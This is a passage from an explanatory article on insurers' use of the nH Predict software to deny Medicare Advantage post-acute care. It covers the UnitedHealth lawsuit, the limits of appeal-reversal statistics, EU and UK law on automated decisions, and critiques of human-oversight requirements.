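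Pressure on the coordinators could have a similar effect. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. This target would give coordinators a reason to refer patients to a physician as soon as the predicted days ran out.

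No court has decided whether any of this broke UnitedHealth's promises. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims he let continue depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how much money UnitedHealth expected to save. The company did not have to hand over the source code. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

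The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. That is consistent with the allegation, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures at the same time as the software, so the rise can't show which of them caused it. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

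### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News stories and social media posts often report the 90% as nH Predict's error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, though, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

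Official figures have the same problem to a lesser degree.

| | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that reversed the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| The same, where naviHealth decided | 14% | Not reported | 97% |

The first row is from KFF and includes partial reversals. The other two are from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) that covers 19 insurers. Across Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 470,000 refusals in 2024 and won about 380,000 times. They did not appeal about 3.6 million others. If one in ten of those was wrong, there were nearly as many uncorrected errors as corrected ones.

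Reversed refusals are a biased sample for several reasons. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so the reversal rate among appeals probably overstates the error rate among all refusals. But the sickest patients, and those with nobody to help them, may not appeal even when they would win. As KFF points out, a reversal can also mean that the first request lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case the refusal was reasonable given the incomplete file. Insurers and their contractors may also interpret the same criteria differently. The inspector general suggested this as one reason for the high reversal rate of contractors' decisions, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

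Because nobody appeals an approval, an insurer that learned only from appeals would find out about wrong denials but never about wrong approvals, so it would only learn to approve more.

Even so, a 95% reversal rate is alarming. For every 1,000 nursing facility requests, insurers refused 120, patients appealed about 22 of those, and insurers reversed all but one. Something was going wrong at the first review, whether in the criteria, the reviewers or the collection of documents. The problem is older than today's AI. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that insurers reversed 75% of appealed refusals.

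The 97% figure for naviHealth is also weaker evidence against nH Predict than it looks. It covers requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. UnitedHealth also refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, where it says naviHealth does not use the program. If UnitedHealth's account is right, and naviHealth was already not using the program for rehabilitation hospitals in June 2024, then people refused many requests without it, and banning it would not have helped those patients.

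### Turning appeals into tests and better rules

Appeals are still useful because each contains a refusal, the reason for it and a second opinion. An insurer can use them much as Nurture Boss used its chatbot transcripts. In a hypothetical example, an insurer sorts 1,000 overturned refusals of nursing care by the second reviewer's reason for disagreeing.

| Why the insurer reversed the refusal | Cases | What to change |
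|---|---|---|
| The doctor sent missing notes | 430 | Ask for the notes before refusing |
| The patient could walk 50 metres but couldn't manage at home | 310 | The rule on walking |
| The first reviewer misread the rule | 160 | Training, and the wording of the rule |
| Other reasons | 100 | Nothing yet |

The second row leads to a rule in the insurer's guidelines that treats a patient who can walk 50 metres with a frame as ready to go home, regardless of whether she has stairs or anyone to help her. The insurer drafts a new rule that takes both into account and tests it on last year's requests, including those that nobody appealed. If the new rule would approve 2,000 patients whom the old one refused, physicians can read a random 200 of those cases to check that the approvals make sense. The clearest cases become regression tests, along with some cases in which the patient really was ready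 to go home.

To correct for the bias in appeals, the insurer also needs a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. Independent physicians could review 400 of them, after asking the treating doctors for any missing notes. If they thought 80 were wrong, the estimated error rate among unchallenged refusals would be 20%, give or take 4 percentage points.

Outsiders can't do this analysis yet, because insurers report only totals that aren't broken down by service. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. KFF reports that CMS is piloting more detailed data collection in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the inspector general's three other recommendations, one of which was to fix whatever was going wrong in the first reviews. The inspector general also plans to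 read a sample of case files, which could show how many refusals were wrong.

Insurers already use past decisions in a cruder way, called *gold carding*, by exempting doctors with good records from prior authorisation. CMS has set up such an exemption for suppliers of some medical equipment, who can qualify if it approved at least 90% of their requests. This spares reliable suppliers a lot of paperwork, but CMS may have refused up to one in ten of a qualifying supplier's past requests, and nobody will now review similar ones in advance. As with Meta's runbooks, the record also stops growing once the exemption begins, unless CMS keeps checking a sample.

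### What a person can add

One reason to have a person make serious decisions is that the file may omit important facts. The woman with the broken hip may live up three flights of stairs with a husband who can't lift her. A physician who calls the hospital can find this out, but one who reads only the file has the same information as the software. So this argument supports human review only if reviewers have the time and freedom to ask questions.

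A second reason is that people who lose something important deserve an explanation. Software can write a fluent one, but it may not describe what actually caused the refusal. A person can be questioned about her reasons, though she may also invent them afterwards. Accountability is a stronger argument, because a physician, unlike a program, can lose her licence for signing refusals without reading them. Finally, patients need to be able to argue with somebody who can change the outcome. In Arizona, doctors reported spending more than an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation with a WISeR reviewer, and then waiting weeks for it.

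European and British law protect these interests in different ways.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Organisations may not make decisions with serious effects solely by automated means, with some exceptions. Where an exception relies on consent or a contract, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Limits are strictest for sensitive data, such as health records | Since February 2026 |
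| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | From December 2027 for most listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's requirements, most of which would have applied from August of that year. Even when the requirements do apply, they may not cover a case like UnitedHealth's, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision about whether to pay for a treatment.

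Article 22 could apply to such a decision, depending on what "solely" means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, predicting a patient's length of stay might count as an automated decision if physicians nearly always followed the prediction.

The British test focuses most directly on what the reviewer did. The Information Commissioner's Office asks whether the reviewer had the authority and competence to change the result, and whether she considered the relevant information instead of accepting the software's output. Cigna's doctors had the authority, but they spent only 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they would clearly fail the second part, as would the manager who rejected every candidate scored "red". UnitedHealth's physicians might pass, but a regulator would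 have to check their case files and working times to find out.

### When a required reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rest on the assumption, unsupported by the evidence, that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. If people can't, the requirement leaves the mistakes in place and creates a false sense of security. It also lets a government or vendor defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who signs the decisions, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

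The insurance cases fit this worry quite well. Cohere Health and UnitedHealth both answer criticism by saying that their software never refuses care, but neither answer includes a figure for how often their clinicians correct a wrong recommendation. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which shows how low such a figure can be.

Despite Green's objection, requiring a human to make each refusal can help patients even if reviewers are mediocre. It makes refusals more expensive, as long as each one takes a physician several minutes, and it gives patients a named person to challenge. But the objection does undermine the idea that adding a reviewer is enough to make a poor system acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its oversight works, which the public could review before the system goes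 into use. CMS launched WISeR without even the congressional review required by law, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government.

An insurer could produce much of this evidence cheaply. It could take old requests that a panel of independent physicians unanimously agreed it should approve, attach a recommendation to refuse, and mix them into its reviewers' ordinary work. No patient would be affected, because the cases are closed. If each of naviHealth's 122 physicians got two such cases a month, the company would have almost 3,000 results in a year. If these reviewers upheld most of the wrong recommendations, hiring more of them would not help. The insurer would have to hide the recommendation until they had reached their own verdict, or stop using the software.
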